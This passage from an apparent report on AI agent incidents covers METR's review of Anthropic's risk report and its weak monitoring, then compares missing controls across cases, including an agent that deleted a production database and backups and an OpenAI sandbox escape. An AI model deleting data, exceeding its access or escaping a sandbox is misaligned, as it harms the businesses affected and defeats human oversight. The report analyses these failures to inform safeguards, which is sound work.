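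Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because the safeguards or training were good enough. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

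The last finding is a reason for caution when comparing companies by what they publish. Anthropic discloses more about its internal controls than most firms, yet an informed outsider formed a lower opinion after seeing unpublished material. The risk report also covers a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the table of contents of *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi.

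METR's review was based only on Anthropic's internal report and was not an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they did not test a sandbox or examine an agent's credentials themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, none of them to its conclusions. This process makes the critical findings more believable, since Anthropic had good reason to object to any mistakes.

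METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw far more confidential material for this assessment and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the assessment.

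Large AI developers are practically the only firms that get this kind of outside review. An earlier METR pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, looked at agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For a small British firm, the nearest equivalent is probably the technical check for Cyber Essentials Plus, which was not designed for agents.

### The missing controls compared

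Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI each have far more than 250 employees, the threshold for a large firm in UK statistics. PocketOS's founder describes it as a small business.

| Case | Size of firm | Main missing control | Who could have added it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Small | Narrow token; separate backups; confirmation before deletion | PocketOS and its host, Railway |
| Gym booking | Not known | Permission checks in the booking system; user's approval | Software supplier and user |
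| Drift tokens | One supplier; over 700 customers of various sizes | Limits on exports; faster detection of unusual use | Salesloft and Salesforce |
| AWS outage | Large | Narrower permissions; a second person's approval | Amazon |
| Anthropic's July tests | Large | Verified sandbox; live monitoring | Anthropic and its testing partner |
| OpenAI's sandbox escape | Large | Stronger isolation; fewer standing privileges | OpenAI |

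Excessive access contributed to the failures at both PocketOS and Amazon, so Amazon's size alone did not protect it from a basic mistake. The firms differed more in how they could respond. Amazon could change its own approval rules and sells the agent that caused the trouble, while PocketOS needed its host to change how deletion works. Anthropic and OpenAI could stop important work for days or weeks while they repaired their defences, but a firm with one product and a few staff would struggle to pause for that long.

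The table is not a reliable guide to which failures are most common, because these cases became well known for being dramatic, affecting many people or involving a famous company. Nobody has counted the similar agents that caused no harm, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. The surveys give rates, but these depend mainly on what each sponsor counted.

### Failures that nobody reports

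Incidents at large firms are also more likely to become public. Current and former customers, regulators and journalists watch the large AI developers closely, and these companies publish regular reports on their models. Amazon's outage became widely known because people familiar with it spoke to a major newspaper. PocketOS had no such audience, and its case might have remained private if Crane had not written about it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its incident monitor (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)), but the monitor relies on news coverage and so omits incidents that the press does not report.

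A small firm often has good reasons to keep quiet about an agent's mistake. Admitting it may lose the firm customers, and the firm has no press office to explain what went wrong. If the online shop's agent sent six wrong refunds of £40, the owner would probably correct the settings and accept the £240 loss.

Other failures go unreported because the firm never discovers them. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but nothing stops working when an agent reads a confidential file. Without a log, the firm cannot easily find out later that the agent opened the file, and the Spanish statistics showed that small firms keep logs far less often than large ones.

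Better-equipped organisations miss intrusions too. Anthropic said that none of the organisations affected by its July incidents, including a security company, had noticed anything before it contacted them.
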